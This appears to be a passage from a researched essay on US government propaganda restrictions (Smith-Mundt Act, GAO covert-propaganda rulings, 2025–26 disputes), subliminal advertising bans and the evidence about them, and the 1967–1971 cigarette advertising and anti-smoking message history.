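Officials acted as though the Act forbade distribution at home. When Americans wanted to see a government film about John F. Kennedy in 1965, Congress passed a special resolution to release it. Congress charged the Kennedy Center, which received the rights, $122,000 to cover the cost of production, and declared that the release set no precedent.

Two years later an official advisory commission recommended opening the material to the public. Its chairman, Frank Stanton, was the president of CBS, so at least one large broadcaster seems to have stopped fearing competition from the material.

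In 1972, Senator James Buckley of New York wanted to show the film *Czechoslovakia 1968* on television in his state. The United States Information Agency (USIA), which had taken over the State Department's information work, had made the film. The Justice Department thought the broadcast was legal because the agency could give films to members of Congress on request. Senator William Fulbright disagreed. According to *A Brief History of the Smith-Mundt Act and Why Changing It Matters*, he was already campaigning to shut down the government's foreign broadcasters. He persuaded Congress to amend the Act so that the material "shall not be disseminated within the United States". This was the first explicit ban on domestic dissemination, although the amendment also let students and scholars examine the files.

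In 1985 Senator Edward Zorinsky of Nebraska closed what he saw as the remaining gaps. His amendment barred the agency from spending money "to influence public opinion in the United States" and from distributing any of its programmes there. He wanted to distinguish the country "from the Soviet Union where domestic propaganda is a principal government activity". People now attribute the same motive to the Congress of 1948, but it is much easier to document in 1985.

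The ban kept fairly ordinary things from Americans:

- In 1989 a federal court in Iowa upheld the agency's refusal to let people copy its material word for word and distribute it, although by then anyone could go to Washington and read it.
- In 1998 an appeals court rejected a freedom of information request from researchers and journalists. They had asked for programme material and for the agency's internet addresses.
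- As late as 2012, according to Metzgar, an American university could not officially screen a government documentary about opium in Afghanistan that students could watch on YouTube.

A 1990 amendment did release material through the National Archives, but only after 12 years, when it was of use mainly to historians.

The law contained "no penalties at all", according to a former agency lawyer quoted by Sager, and the government did not pursue Americans who got hold of the material anyway. It still had something like a chilling effect on cautious officials. Critics told the Congressional Research Service that the Defense Department and other agencies had considered themselves bound by the ban, though it did not cover them.

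### Why it stopped working, and what replaced it

The ban assumed that a broadcaster could choose which country received a message. This was roughly true of a film reel in an embassy library, less true of a satellite signal, and not true of a website, which readers in Cairo and Cleveland can open equally easily. Officials who wanted to reach foreigners on Facebook or Twitter had to worry that Americans would see the posts too. By then, Americans could freely watch Russian state television, but the ban left them with no legal right to current Voice of America programmes.

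Representatives Mac Thornberry and Adam Smith proposed a repeal in 2010, which failed, and tried again in 2012. Congress put the second version into the yearly defence bill, and it took effect on 2 July 2013. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2012* (2012) let the State Department and the Broadcasting Board of Governors, which ran the Voice of America, supply material to Americans who asked for it. It also made clear that these agencies could use any medium, even if Americans might be exposed to the material. Stations could now request broadcast-quality recordings or subscribe to a regular supply.

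The reform removed fewer restrictions than its critics feared. The U.S. Agency for Global Media, the board's successor, still may not create programmes for an American audience, as it explains in *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization*. Zorinsky's rule against influencing American opinion also survived, with exceptions for releasing programmes and for information about the agencies' own policies. Sager thinks the exception for programmes is so wide that the rule no longer means anything, and he is probably right, since the programmes exist to influence opinion. The Defense Department remained outside the law, as it always had been. PolitiFact has pointed out that the old Act did not punish news companies for lying, contrary to a popular story.

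Sager's main worry is that a private station can rebroadcast a requested programme without saying who made it, and viewers will take it for independent journalism. He expects the programmes to cover subjects that suit the government accurately and leave out the others, rather than tell crude lies. Audiences can hardly notice such omissions unless they know the source. The concern is reasonable, but Sager was writing soon after the change and supports it with hypothetical examples, not cases under the new law.

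The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported repealing the ban because it kept citizens from seeing what their government was telling the world. The material was exempt from freedom of information requests, so voters could not judge whether it was honest. The ACLU also called the ban "highly paternalistic" for assuming that Americans could not recognise government messages for what they were.

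That argument depends on Americans knowing that a message comes from the government. The ACLU accepted this and asked Congress to require a label on anything the agencies released at home, which is also Sager's solution. Congress did not require one. The sponsor identification rules don't ensure labelling either, since they usually exempt material that a station gets for free. An earlier bill, the Truth in Broadcasting Act of 2005, would have kept the words "PRODUCED BY THE U.S. GOVERNMENT" on screen throughout any government programme. The Senate committee weakened the bill, and it never became law.

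### The yearly ban on "publicity or propaganda"

The Smith-Mundt Act only ever covered agencies that address foreigners, but the spending ban, which Congress has renewed in various forms since 1951, applies to the whole federal government. Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) gives the current wording, which bars using any appropriation for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" that Congress has not authorised.

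The law doesn't define those terms, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has had to define them. It recognises three kinds of forbidden material. Self-aggrandising material glorifies an agency or an official. Purely partisan material helps a party or candidate and has no connection with the agency's work. Covert propaganda appears to come from someone independent, but an agency or its contractor prepared it.

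A covert message can break the rule even if it is accurate. In 1987 the GAO found that the State Department had paid consultants to write newspaper articles supporting its Central America policy. The consultants submitted the articles under their own names, and readers had no way of knowing that the department had paid for them.

The best-known findings concern prepackaged television news. Agencies sent stations finished reports, narrated by someone who sounded like a journalist, and many stations aired them as their own. In May 2004 the GAO ruled against the agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. In January 2005 it ruled against the White House drug office, which had earlier rewarded television networks for anti-drug storylines. The office's own records showed that its reports had reached more than 22 million households. The stations knew the source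 of the reports, but the GAO held that the real audience was the viewers, who had not been told.

That September the GAO also found that the Education Department had broken the ban by paying a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote its policies, and by issuing a video about free tutoring. The department disputed both conclusions. The GAO rejected its defence the following July (Davis, 2006, *GAO Restates Criticism of Agency's Publicity Efforts*).

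Justice Department lawyers had given agencies some grounds for resisting. In 2004 they concluded that a message with a hidden source was covert propaganda only if it also advocated a point of view. Their reading protects useful factual announcements, such as how to enrol in a programme. The GAO's version is much easier to apply, however, because an auditor can check whether viewers were told the source without having to decide whether the message was information or persuasion.

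In December 2015 the GAO applied the same reasoning to social media. The Environmental Protection Agency had written a message and arranged for supporters to post it from their own accounts. The supporters knew the agency had written it, but their followers could not tell this from the posts, so the GAO again found covert propaganda.

An agency that pays for propaganda violates the Antideficiency Act, because it has spent money it didn't legally have. Officials who do this knowingly risk two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. But Sager found that agencies guilty of covert propaganda only sent a report to the President and Congress. The GAO cannot prosecute anyone, and it doesn't object to all government publicity. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services—Obligations for Communication Services* (2023), it cleared a set of communications contracts at the Medicare agency.

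### Open partisanship in 2025 and 2026

The newest disputes concern messages whose source is obvious. On 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown approached, the housing department's website announced that "The Radical Left are going to shut down the government", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Agencies Tell Employees Democrats Are to Blame for Shutdown* (2025). Common Cause (2025), a campaign group, asked the GAO to rule on the message. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) made a similar request about a video that the homeland security department had reportedly told airports to show, in which its secretary, Kristi Noem, blamed Democrats for the shutdown.

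In March 2026 House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) still described the GAO's review as "ongoing" and asked the GAO to cover another video. A message about a shutdown has its effect within days, so a ruling many months later has little chance of limiting it. A lawsuit over messages that blamed Democrats in the names of civil servants did succeed, but the court relied on the employees' First Amendment rights, not on the spending ban. Public Citizen, whose lawyers worked on the case, said the administration had made the employees its "unwilling mouthpieces".

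A larger test came in September 2026, when the government paid for three television advertisements featuring President Trump. They cost nearly $1.5 million, according to Scripps News' *Taxpayers have funded nearly $1.5M in pro-Trump ads* (2026), and drew criticism, including from some Republicans. The advertisements were not covert, because each carried a notice that the government had paid for it. One set images of the President to a song with the refrain "love me". Another used a 2024 campaign speech in which he promised to "cast out the communists, Marxists and fascists".

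The White House defended the taxpayer-funded advertisements by comparing them to those of earlier administrations. Gore, Farley and Robertson (2026) examined this defence with legal experts in *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads*. Some of the experts saw the advertisements as political messages for the midterm elections. The advertisements did not tell people how to use a government programme, which earlier public service announcements had generally done.

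Bauer (2026), in *The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"*, argues that the first announcement was plainly self-aggrandising. He was President Obama's White House counsel and is hardly neutral. But he can cite a 2004 Justice Department opinion that rejected part of the GAO's view of covert propaganda but accepted its rules against self-aggrandising and partisan material as "reasonable and valid". He is much less confident about enforcement, which he thinks will probably depend on Congress.

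Some members of Congress want to bring back the older ban instead. Senator Mike Lee introduced the U.S. Senate's *Charlie Kirk Act* (2025) that September, a week after the conservative activist it is named for was assassinated, and Representative Andy Ogles followed with a House version in December. The bill would again forbid domestic distribution of programmes from the Voice of America and its sister stations, and restore the 12-year wait. It would not have stopped the housing department's banner, the airport video or the Trump advertisements, because it applies only to the agency that broadcasts abroad. It contains no penalties, and it lets that agency keep publishing on the internet but doesn't specify how to keep Americans from reading the material.

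## Subliminal advertising bans since 1957

Bans on subliminal messages are the clearest example of a technique ban, a rule that restricts the method of persuasion instead of the speaker. Broadcasters and governments began adopting these bans in response to one man's account of an experiment in a New Jersey cinema, before anyone had shown that the method worked.

### The popcorn experiment

On 12 September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary called a press conference to announce a new company, Subliminal Projection, according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*. He described a six-week test at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. During *Picnic*, he said, a special projector had flashed "Hungry? Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history published by the advertising agencies'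 trade body, reports that Vicary claimed sales gains of 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola.

Vicary gave these figures to a decimal place but never published a report that would let anyone check them. He also never explained why the method should work three times as well for popcorn as for Coca-Cola. Scientific American's *Don’t Blame Psychologists (Do) for Subliminal Advertising* (1958) reported that three psychologists at the University of Michigan dismissed the cinema test as vague and uncontrolled, and worried that public disgust would damage their profession.

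The public was ready to believe him. Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, a bestseller about advertisers' psychological methods, came out the same year. Pratkanis (1992), in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, recalls that Americans just after the Korean War were already talking about brainwashing and mind control. About 20 members of Congress wrote to the FCC, Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) reported, and some people who complained to the FTC feared that the technique would plant foreign ideologies. Fullerton (2010), in *A virtual social H‐bomb*, calls many of the reactions "fearful and wildly overblown".

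William Dawson, a Republican congressman from Utah, wanted an immediate moratorium. The FCC's chairman, John Doerfer, assured him that the agency was investigating, Time reported, but doubted that it had full jurisdiction. The FCC's engineers expected viewers to notice something, even if they couldn't read it, because a television picture stays on the screen for about a thirtieth of a second, a hundred times as long as Vicary's flash. Vicary said he had solved this problem but declined to say how. He added that the messages could reach only people who were already receptive, a much smaller claim than the headlines suggested.

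Some stations were already trying subliminal messages. Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* describes how WTWO, a television station in Bangor, Maine, superimposed "WRITE W-TWO" on its film programmes for one frame in every 250. It did this on alternate days and counted the letters it received. After two months the station's president could not tell whether the message had any effect. He couldn't see it, though his engineer sometimes could. A Texas radio station was selling "Radio Active Iso-Spots", brief phrases about shoes and credit spoken quietly over music. These were barely subliminal, since listeners could hear them.

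On 13 January 1958 Vicary's company gave a demonstration for the FCC, members of Congress and reporters, flashing the popcorn message during a television programme. The audience saw nothing, as the company had promised, and one senator joked that he wanted a hot dog. The company said the technique would not turn a Republican into a Democrat but could get people out to vote. The demonstration gave no evidence that the technique worked, because the audience would also have seen nothing if the projector had been off.

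### The tests and the admission

The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran a better test a few weeks later. It flashed a message 352 times during *Close-Up*, a popular Sunday programme, telling viewers to telephone at once. Vokey reports in *Subliminal Messages* that calls did not increase. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, about 500 wrote in and none guessed correctly. Almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the programme. They had presumably heard about Vicary's popcorn claims, so their letters are better evidence that his publicity influenced people than that subliminal messages did.

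In Indiana, the researchers Melvin De Fleur and Robert Petranoff worked with a commercial station, WTTV, to superimpose faint messages on its nightly film. The messages first told viewers to watch the newsreader Frank Edwards and later promoted a product. They had no clear effect. In another week, the station ran ordinary advertisements for the product, designed to attract as much attention as possible, and sales rose by 282%.

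At Vicary's own demonstrations, his machine often failed to work, and when it did work nobody in the audience felt any urge to obey. An independent research company then ran a controlled test of the device and found no increase in sales of popcorn or Coca-Cola. In a 1962 interview, Vicary admitted that his firm had done no research beyond what it needed to file for a patent, and that its data were "too small to be meaningful". Vokey concludes that the famous study never happened. Vicary's admission is also consistent with a small trial that he greatly exaggerated, but either way the sales figures have no value as evidence.

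The admission hardly affected public belief. Within months of the original story, 41% of Americans in one survey had heard of subliminal advertising. By the 1980s more than 80% had, and about 70% of those thought it increased sales.

### A ban in several legal forms

American broadcasters acted before the government did. Their trade association, whose 1939 code had kept Father Coughlin off many stations, sent members a memo about subliminal advertising in November 1957 and banned it in its radio and television codes in May 1958. Schiller points out in *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a 1982–83 law review note, that the codes provided no way to enforce the ban and that the association never looked for violations. Two bills in the House of Representatives died in committee. The FCC only advised stations in 1957 to proceed with "caution", and as late as 1971 it was willing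 to allow subliminal messages in entertainment programmes.

Two events in 1973 changed the FCC's position. Wilson Bryan Key, who had taught at a Canadian university, published *Subliminal Seduction*, which claimed that advertisers routinely hid sexual words and images in their advertisements, such as the word "sex" in the ice cubes of a gin advertisement. Vokey objects that images Key and his readers can see are not subliminal. But before Christmas that year, several stations broadcast a commercial for a children's game, Husker-Du, that did contain a hidden message, "GET IT". The company blamed an overenthusiastic young man at a production house in Minneapolis.

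On 24 January 1974 the FCC responded to the complaints with a public notice declaring subliminal techniques "contrary to the public interest". The notice added, "Whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive." The FCC therefore did not have to prove that the hidden words had led anyone to buy a game, which it probably could not have done.

The FCC's 1974 notice is a statement of policy with less legal force than some other rules, though journalists often call it a ban. FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* shows that the FCC's regulatory entry on the subject only cites the notice and a 1977 information bulletin, and doesn't prohibit anything itself. The FCC could hold a violation against a station when the station applied to renew its licence, but a company that made or paid for the commercial had no licence that the FCC could refuse to renew.

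| Rule | Key words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US broadcasters' codes, 1958 | Barred members from using the technique | Voluntary; the codes ended in the early 1980s |
| FCC notice, 1974 | "contrary to the public interest" | Policy statement that can count against a station's licence |
| US alcohol advertising rules, 1984 | "Subliminal or similar techniques are prohibited" | Binding on the drinks industry |
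| European broadcasting directive, since 1989 | Advertising "shall not use subliminal techniques" | Obliges member states to put the ban into national law |
| British Communications Act 2003 | "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred" | Obliges Ofcom to ban the technique in a code that binds stations |

The American alcohol rules followed a 1981 hearing at which the Wine Institute and the brewer Schlitz supported a ban. Coors, Seagram and the advertising agencies called a ban unnecessary, some because they thought nobody used the technique and others because they thought existing rules covered it. Charles Adams, who spoke for the agencies, said that hiding a message in a commercial would take a conspiracy of the advertiser, the agency, the production house and the station. When someone asked whether anybody checked commercials for hidden messages, he said nobody did,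 as far as he knew, because the industry was confident there were none.

The definitions in these bans matter more than the penalties. The beer rule in *Advertising of Malt Beverages*, in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), covers very short images or sounds that people can't perceive "at a normal level of awareness". It applies to failed attempts as well as successful ones, so an official doesn't have to show that the message influenced anybody. But a brewer could argue that a message was perceptible, and therefore legal, because some viewers noticed it.

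British television law has included a ban on subliminal techniques since the 1960s. The current version, in the section of the Communications Act 2003 headed *OFCOM's standards code*, forbids techniques that exploit the possibility of influencing people's minds when they are not "fully aware" of what has happened. It covers programmes as well as advertisements and does not require the message to be brief. Read literally, it could apply to a great deal of ordinary advertising, since few viewers are fully aware of why a commercial contains the images it does. The European directive does not define "subliminal", a word the EU used again in its AI Act of 2024.

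### Looking for the hidden word

For years American enforcement consisted mostly of referrals. When Schiller called the FCC in September 1981, an official said that questions came up occasionally but "no one has been caught doing it yet". The FCC sent such inquiries to the FTC, which referred Schiller back to the FCC's policy statement and said it would need proof that someone had used the technique intentionally and that it had significantly affected commerce. Neither agency was looking for violations, so the lack of cases doesn't show that there were none.

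In 1978 the FCC approved a subliminal broadcast to help police in Wichita, Kansas, catch a serial killer who had been writing to the local media. The agency made what Time called an "emergency exception" so that a television station could flash a message urging him to contact the police chief. He did not respond, and the police did not catch him until 2005.

The most prominent American case came in the 2000 presidential election, when the Republican National Committee ran a 30-second commercial attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan. As the announcer said "bureaucrats decide", fragments of the word "bureaucrats" appeared on the screen. For one frame out of 900, the fragment was "RATS", in letters larger than any other word in the commercial. PBS NewsHour's *Bush Defends "Rats" Ad* (2000) puts the cost of airing the commercial at $2.5 million, which paid for 4,400 showings across 33 cities.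 The word appeared for a thirtieth of a second each time, or less than two and a half minutes across all those broadcasts.

The commercial ran for about two weeks before the press reported on it. A Democrat in Seattle had noticed something odd, and playing the ad frame by frame revealed the word. The ad's creator called the effect a "visual drumbeat" meant to attract attention and denied intending a hidden message. George W. Bush, the Republican candidate, said he believed this, and that one frame in 900 hardly made a conspiracy. The word's size and position make an accident hard to believe, but the creator may have meant it as a visual joke for people who caught it.

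Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and John Breaux of Louisiana, asked the FCC to investigate. The agency has no power over political parties, as CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC* explains, so it could only question the stations. It wrote to 217 that might have shown the commercial. CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt* summarises the letter, which asked each station:

- whether it had broadcast the commercial, when, and how many times;
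- whether anyone there had known that the word flashed on the screen;
- if so, why the station had decided to broadcast it anyway.

The letter quoted the 1974 policy and said that the FCC had "made no determination". The head of the FCC's Enforcement Bureau, not the commissioners, answered the two senators, and the FCC (2001) lists that answer among its actions for 9 March. The FCC penalised no station.

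The 1974 policy was badly suited to this complaint. It treats subliminal broadcasts as deliberate deception, but the people who might have meant to deceive were at the Republican National Committee and its advertising firm. The stations had received a finished tape, and the word was hard to notice at normal speed. Punishing the stations would have forced every station to inspect every commercial frame by frame, which would have been expensive in 2000, though software can now do it cheaply.

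An Australian case shows that a regulator can find a breach when the broadcaster itself is responsible. During the 2007 ARIA music awards, Network Ten showed sponsors' logos for single frames in the rapid sequences that introduced the nominees. *Media Watch*, a programme on the public broadcaster ABC, exposed this. The Australian regulator found that Ten had breached the commercial television code, which covers messages "below or near the threshold of normal awareness". Because the code included the word "near", Ten could not escape by showing that attentive viewers had seen the logos. A recording was enough to prove the breach, and the regulator did not have to establish whether anyone had bought anything.

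### What subliminal messages can do

Some kinds of unconscious perception are real, and psychologists have known about them since the nineteenth century. Vokey distinguishes two thresholds. Below the subjective threshold, people say they saw nothing and are only guessing, yet their guesses can still beat chance. The objective threshold is lower. Guesses about messages below it are no better than chance, and Vokey finds no compelling evidence that these messages affect people. Vokey places Vicary's flash well below the objective threshold, in which case it couldn't have sold popcorn even if the machine had worked perfectly.

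The most careful test of a commercial product involved self-help tapes, which played music or the sound of waves over supposedly inaudible messages. In 1991 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and three colleagues, including Pratkanis, gave tapes to 237 volunteers who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem. Some tapes were labelled correctly and others had the memory and self-esteem labels swapped, and neither the volunteers nor the staff who tested them knew which. After a month of daily listening, the hidden messages had made no difference. Scores rose a little on both measures whichever tape people had used, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

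In 1996, Charles Trappey combined 23 experiments on consumer choice and found an average correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal advertising and what people chose. The messages therefore accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in choices, but even an effect that small would be valuable to a soft drink company in a large market. If customers split evenly between two brands overall, a correlation of 0.06 corresponds to 53% choosing the advertised brand with the message and 47% without it. However, most of the experiments were small, and journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the true effect could easily be zero.

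Better evidence for a real effect appeared in 2006. The Dutch psychologist Johan Karremans and two colleagues asked students to watch for small changes in strings of letters on a screen. Before each string, the screen showed either "Lipton Ice" or a meaningless rearrangement of its letters for 23 milliseconds, about 70 times as long as Vicary's flash. The students then said which of two drinks they would choose. The first experiment had 61 students. The second had 105, and the researchers made some of them thirsty with a salty sweet. Flashing the brand name made students more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty.

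Other laboratories have found effects with similar limits. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* (Bustin, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which tired people, but not rested ones, took more dextrose pills of a brand whose name had flashed during a computer game. Karremans's group reported in 2011 that the method did not increase choices of a drink that people already chose out of habit, which makes it less useful to Coca-Cola than to a small competitor.

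Bustin and colleagues ran their own version online with 140 American adults. The words "Red Bull" or a scrambled equivalent appeared 30 times for 33 milliseconds each, and participants then rated how likely they would be to order the drink if they had to stay up late. The average was 3.41 out of 7 for those shown the brand and 2.57 for the others, a correlation of 0.19. The effect was larger among people who enjoy risk and excitement, and absent among those who don't. Participants only reported what they would do in a hypothetical situation, and none of them bought a drink.

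The flashes may not have been subliminal either. The researchers could not control the exact timing because participants used their own computers, and they acknowledge that some people may have been faintly aware of the words. *Subliminal Priming* (Elgendi, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports that some people can detect faces shown for 33 milliseconds, and that people in experiments have grasped the meaning of pictures shown for only 13 milliseconds. A single frame of American television lasts about 33 milliseconds. The FCC's engineers were therefore right in 1957 to think that brevity alone would not reliably hide a message on television. A broadcaster would also have to make the image faint, as the Indiana researchers did.

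In 2008, Joel Weinberger and Drew Westen tested the word from the Republican commercial. People who had "RATS" flashed at them before a photograph of an unfamiliar politician rated him more negatively than people shown other letters. This is some evidence that the word could affect a first impression. But the experiment can't show that the commercial changed anyone's vote, because voters already knew Gore, who had been vice-president for almost eight years, and both candidates' commercials were competing with months of news.

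Some journalists thought the new findings revived Vicary's idea. Ornes (2008), in *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, wrote that credible research suggested subliminal advertising could very well work. But in the successful experiments, people sat in front of a screen, gave their full attention to the spot where the word appeared, and made a decision soon afterwards. Television viewers look away, sit at different distances, and may not reach a shop until the next day. To support Vicary's claim, researchers would have to show hidden messages in randomly chosen cinemas or regions and find a difference in sales. The field tests of the 1950s came closest to this and found no effect, though they were crude enough to miss a small one.

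### A cheap precaution or a distraction

The best defence of the bans is that they suppress no opinion or information, since an advertiser who can't flash "Drink Coca-Cola" can still say it aloud. Schiller also argued that subliminal messages are not really speech under the First Amendment, because nobody can answer a message without knowing that it exists. The argument relies on Schiller's very credulous view of Key's claims, but the point about answering is sound, and it distinguishes subliminal messages from fairness complaints, sedition pamphlets and beer commercials, which listeners can dispute.

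Companies had little reason to resist the bans. Broadcasters soon recognised that the stigma would probably cancel out any gains, according to *The Subliminal*, an account written some forty years after Vicary. A 1994 survey of advertising practitioners by Martha Rogers and Christine Seiler concluded that they did not use the technique. Anyone who did use it would probably not have admitted it, but the occasional real cases, such as Husker-Du, were isolated and the advertisers quickly withdrew them. The bans are also useful in case someone discovers a method that does affect purchases, because the rule will already be in place before the companies selling the method are rich enough to lobby against it.

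The opposing view is that regulators concentrated on a trick that didn't work and left effective persuasion alone. Snopes complains of the time, money and effort spent protecting people from something harmless, but this amounted to only a few hearings, notices and letters. A more serious objection is that the bans falsely implied that hidden messages control people, while visible ones leave them free to judge for themselves. The encyclopedia article *Advertising, Subliminal* observes that the public largely accepts conventional advertising as unavoidable but would demand a ban if it discovered real subliminal advertisements.

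Elgendi and colleagues report that messages people can consciously perceive generally have stronger and longer-lasting effects on behaviour than subliminal ones. In the Indiana test, it was the ordinary commercials that sold the product. Packard's book was mostly about visible advertising that used psychological research to exploit insecurity and desire, which none of the subliminal rules limited. Cigarette companies were advertising on television every night during the winter when members of Congress were writing to the FCC about subliminal messages.

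It is much harder to show that the scare prevented better regulation. Congress tightened the rules on payola and quiz shows in 1960, so it was able to deal with other kinds of deception while the subliminal scare was still recent. Broadcasters and advertisers, with a great deal of money at stake, opposed restrictions on ordinary advertising and would have done so even if Vicary had never held his press conference. The subliminal bans passed easily because hardly anyone stood to lose from them, so they provide little evidence of whether legislators could ban a technique that worked and that companies relied on.

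## Cigarette and children's advertising on television, 1967 to 1990

The bans on subliminal advertising did not cover ordinary commercials. In the 1960s, the most heavily criticised commercials were for cigarettes. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, linked smoking to lung cancer. From 1966 every packet had to carry a warning, but television commercials did not.

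### Free airtime for the case against smoking

In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a young New York lawyer, asked the television station WCBS for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. The commercials made no claims about health, but they showed attractive people enjoying cigarettes, and Banzhaf argued that they presented smoking as "manly, and a necessary part of a rich full life". He considered this one side of a controversial public issue, and argued that under the fairness doctrine the station should also air the other side.

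WCBS replied that it had covered the health risks in its news programmes and had run five free announcements from the American Cancer Society. It also doubted that the fairness doctrine applied to advertising. Banzhaf complained to the FCC that a few programmes could not offset five to ten minutes of cigarette commercials every day. In June 1967 the FCC ruled that any station carrying such commercials must give "a significant amount of time" to the dangers of smoking. It rejected Banzhaf's demand for roughly equal time and let stations choose the messages and the schedule.

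Broadcasters and tobacco companies asked the FCC to reconsider its ruling, and the FCC's *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967) lists their objections. They argued that an advertisement for a lawful product expresses no viewpoint if it doesn't mention health, and that the ruling could not logically be limited to cigarettes. The FCC replied that Congress and official reports had already recognised the danger of cigarettes in particular. It warned stations that it would consider their compliance when they applied to renew their licences.

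The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling in *John F. Banzhaf, III v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968). Judge David Bazelon relied less on the fairness doctrine than on public health. He reasoned that cigarettes endangered life in normal use and that the FCC had accepted the findings of medical authorities instead of judging the science itself. He saw little threat to free speech, since the ruling banned nothing and courts at the time gave product advertising hardly any protection. He also doubted, correctly, that many stations would give up the income from cigarette commercials to avoid the duty. Cigarette companies, unlike the radio preacher Billy James Hargis, were among broadcasters' best customers.

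Stations typically ran about one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020). *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) reports that the three networks broadcast 1,300 messages in 1968 and 1,560 in 1970. The airtime for the 1970 messages was worth $75 million, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials.

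The broadcasters were right that the ruling would be hard to confine to cigarettes. In March 1970 the environmental group Friends of the Earth complained to the FCC that a New York station carried car and petrol commercials without adequately covering air pollution. The FCC refused to extend the cigarette ruling, but an appeals court found no real difference between the cases. In 1974 the FCC stopped applying the fairness doctrine to ordinary product advertising.

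### Smoking before, during and after the messages

The anti-smoking messages began in mid-1967, and most of them stopped when Congress took cigarette commercials off the air in January 1971. This gave economists an imperfect natural experiment. By federal estimates, American adults smoked about 4,280 cigarettes each in 1967, just under 4,000 in 1970 and about 4,150 in 1973. The figure did not fall below 4,000 again until 1978.

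One would expect that pattern if the messages worked. Lewit and colleagues summarise studies by the economists Hamilton (1972), Warner (1977) and Doron (1979), which all found that the messages significantly reduced smoking per head. Warner also estimated that Americans would have smoked 20 to 30% more in 1975 without the whole anti-smoking effort by government and health groups since 1964.

Some estimates of the antismoking messages' effect are hard to believe. The National Cancer Institute repeats an estimate that the messages cut smoking by 531 cigarettes per person a year, while tobacco advertising added only 95. Smoking actually fell by about 300 cigarettes per adult between 1967 and 1970, so the estimate can be right only if smoking would have risen by more than 200 without the messages.

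Other factors may also have reduced smoking in these years. Ippolito, Murphy and Sant argued in 1979 that smokers were simply reacting late to the Surgeon General's report. The teenagers in Lewit and colleagues' survey also faced prices about 8% higher, after inflation, once the messages had begun, although this may partly reflect where the survey was conducted at the time. Lewit and colleagues' best estimate is that a 10% price rise cuts adult smoking by about 4%. On that basis, an 8% rise would explain a fall of about 3%, nearly half of the 7% that occurred.

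Most of these studies also treated the messages as either present or absent, which ignores how many people saw them. Gallet and Agarwal (1999) make a similar criticism of studies that treat the whole health scare as a sudden shift in demand, and instead use a model in which smokers' behaviour changes gradually.

The study of teenagers is more persuasive because it looked at individuals. Lewit and colleagues used a government survey of 5,308 young people aged 12 to 17, about a third of whom were interviewed before the messages began. Before the messages, 14.6% smoked. After adjusting for price, family income and other characteristics, the study found that the share was 3 percentage points lower while the messages ran. The reduction was 5.2 points in the first year but only 2.6 in the third, so the effect seems to have weakened. The messages had little or no effect on the total number of cigarettes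 teenagers smoked.

Before the anti-smoking messages aired, each extra hour of television a teenager watched went with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in the chance of smoking. While they aired, the rise was only 0.3 points. A delayed reaction to the Surgeon General's report should have affected light and heavy viewers alike, so this is fairly good evidence that the messages themselves had an effect. It isn't conclusive, because the survey didn't ask whether parents smoked, and the results were much weaker when Lewit and colleagues estimated how many messages each teenager had seen.

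### Why the tobacco companies gave up television

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, speaking for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, told the Senate that cigarette companies would stop broadcast advertising by September 1970. In return he wanted protection from antitrust law, which might otherwise have treated a joint withdrawal as collusion. Congress instead passed a ban, which took effect on 2 January 1971.

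Doron (1979), in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, explains why the cigarette companies were so willing to leave the air. They advertised mainly to take smokers from each other, and none could safely stop while its rivals continued. A ban stopped them all at once, made it harder for a new company to enter the market, and ended the stations' duty to broadcast anti-smoking messages. In 1968 the brokers Smith, Barney had estimated that leaving the air would raise earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies. Broadcasters had more to lose and proposed phasing the commercials out over four years, but the tobacco companies rejected the proposal.

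Doron calls it "virtually certain" that the industry prospered because of the ban. The motives he describes are convincing, but the companies were also under pressure. In February 1969 the FCC proposed its own broadcast ban, so the companies, expecting to lose their commercials anyway, had good reason to negotiate.

Cigarette companies spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, even though they bought more space in print. They also sponsored sports events and put their names up in stadiums, which kept their brands on television without commercials. The number of anti-smoking messages fell by almost 80% from its 1969 level, and stations showed many of the remaining ones at times when few young people were watching. The National Cancer Institute finds no systematic national advertising against smoking between then and 2000.

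Doron's evidence that smoking increased after the ban is weaker than his title suggests. He reports that total cigarette sales grew by an average of 2.5% a year over the next five years, but the adult population was growing too, and smoking per adult rose by only about 3% over the whole period. Doron also says young people took up smoking in increasing numbers. In the surveys Lewit and colleagues cite, the share of 12- to 18-year-olds who smoked barely changed, from 15.2% in 1970 to 15.6% in 1974, because a rise among girls roughly offset a fall among boys. Milder cigarettes also make the sales figures harder to interpret, since some smokers needed more of them to get the same nicotine.

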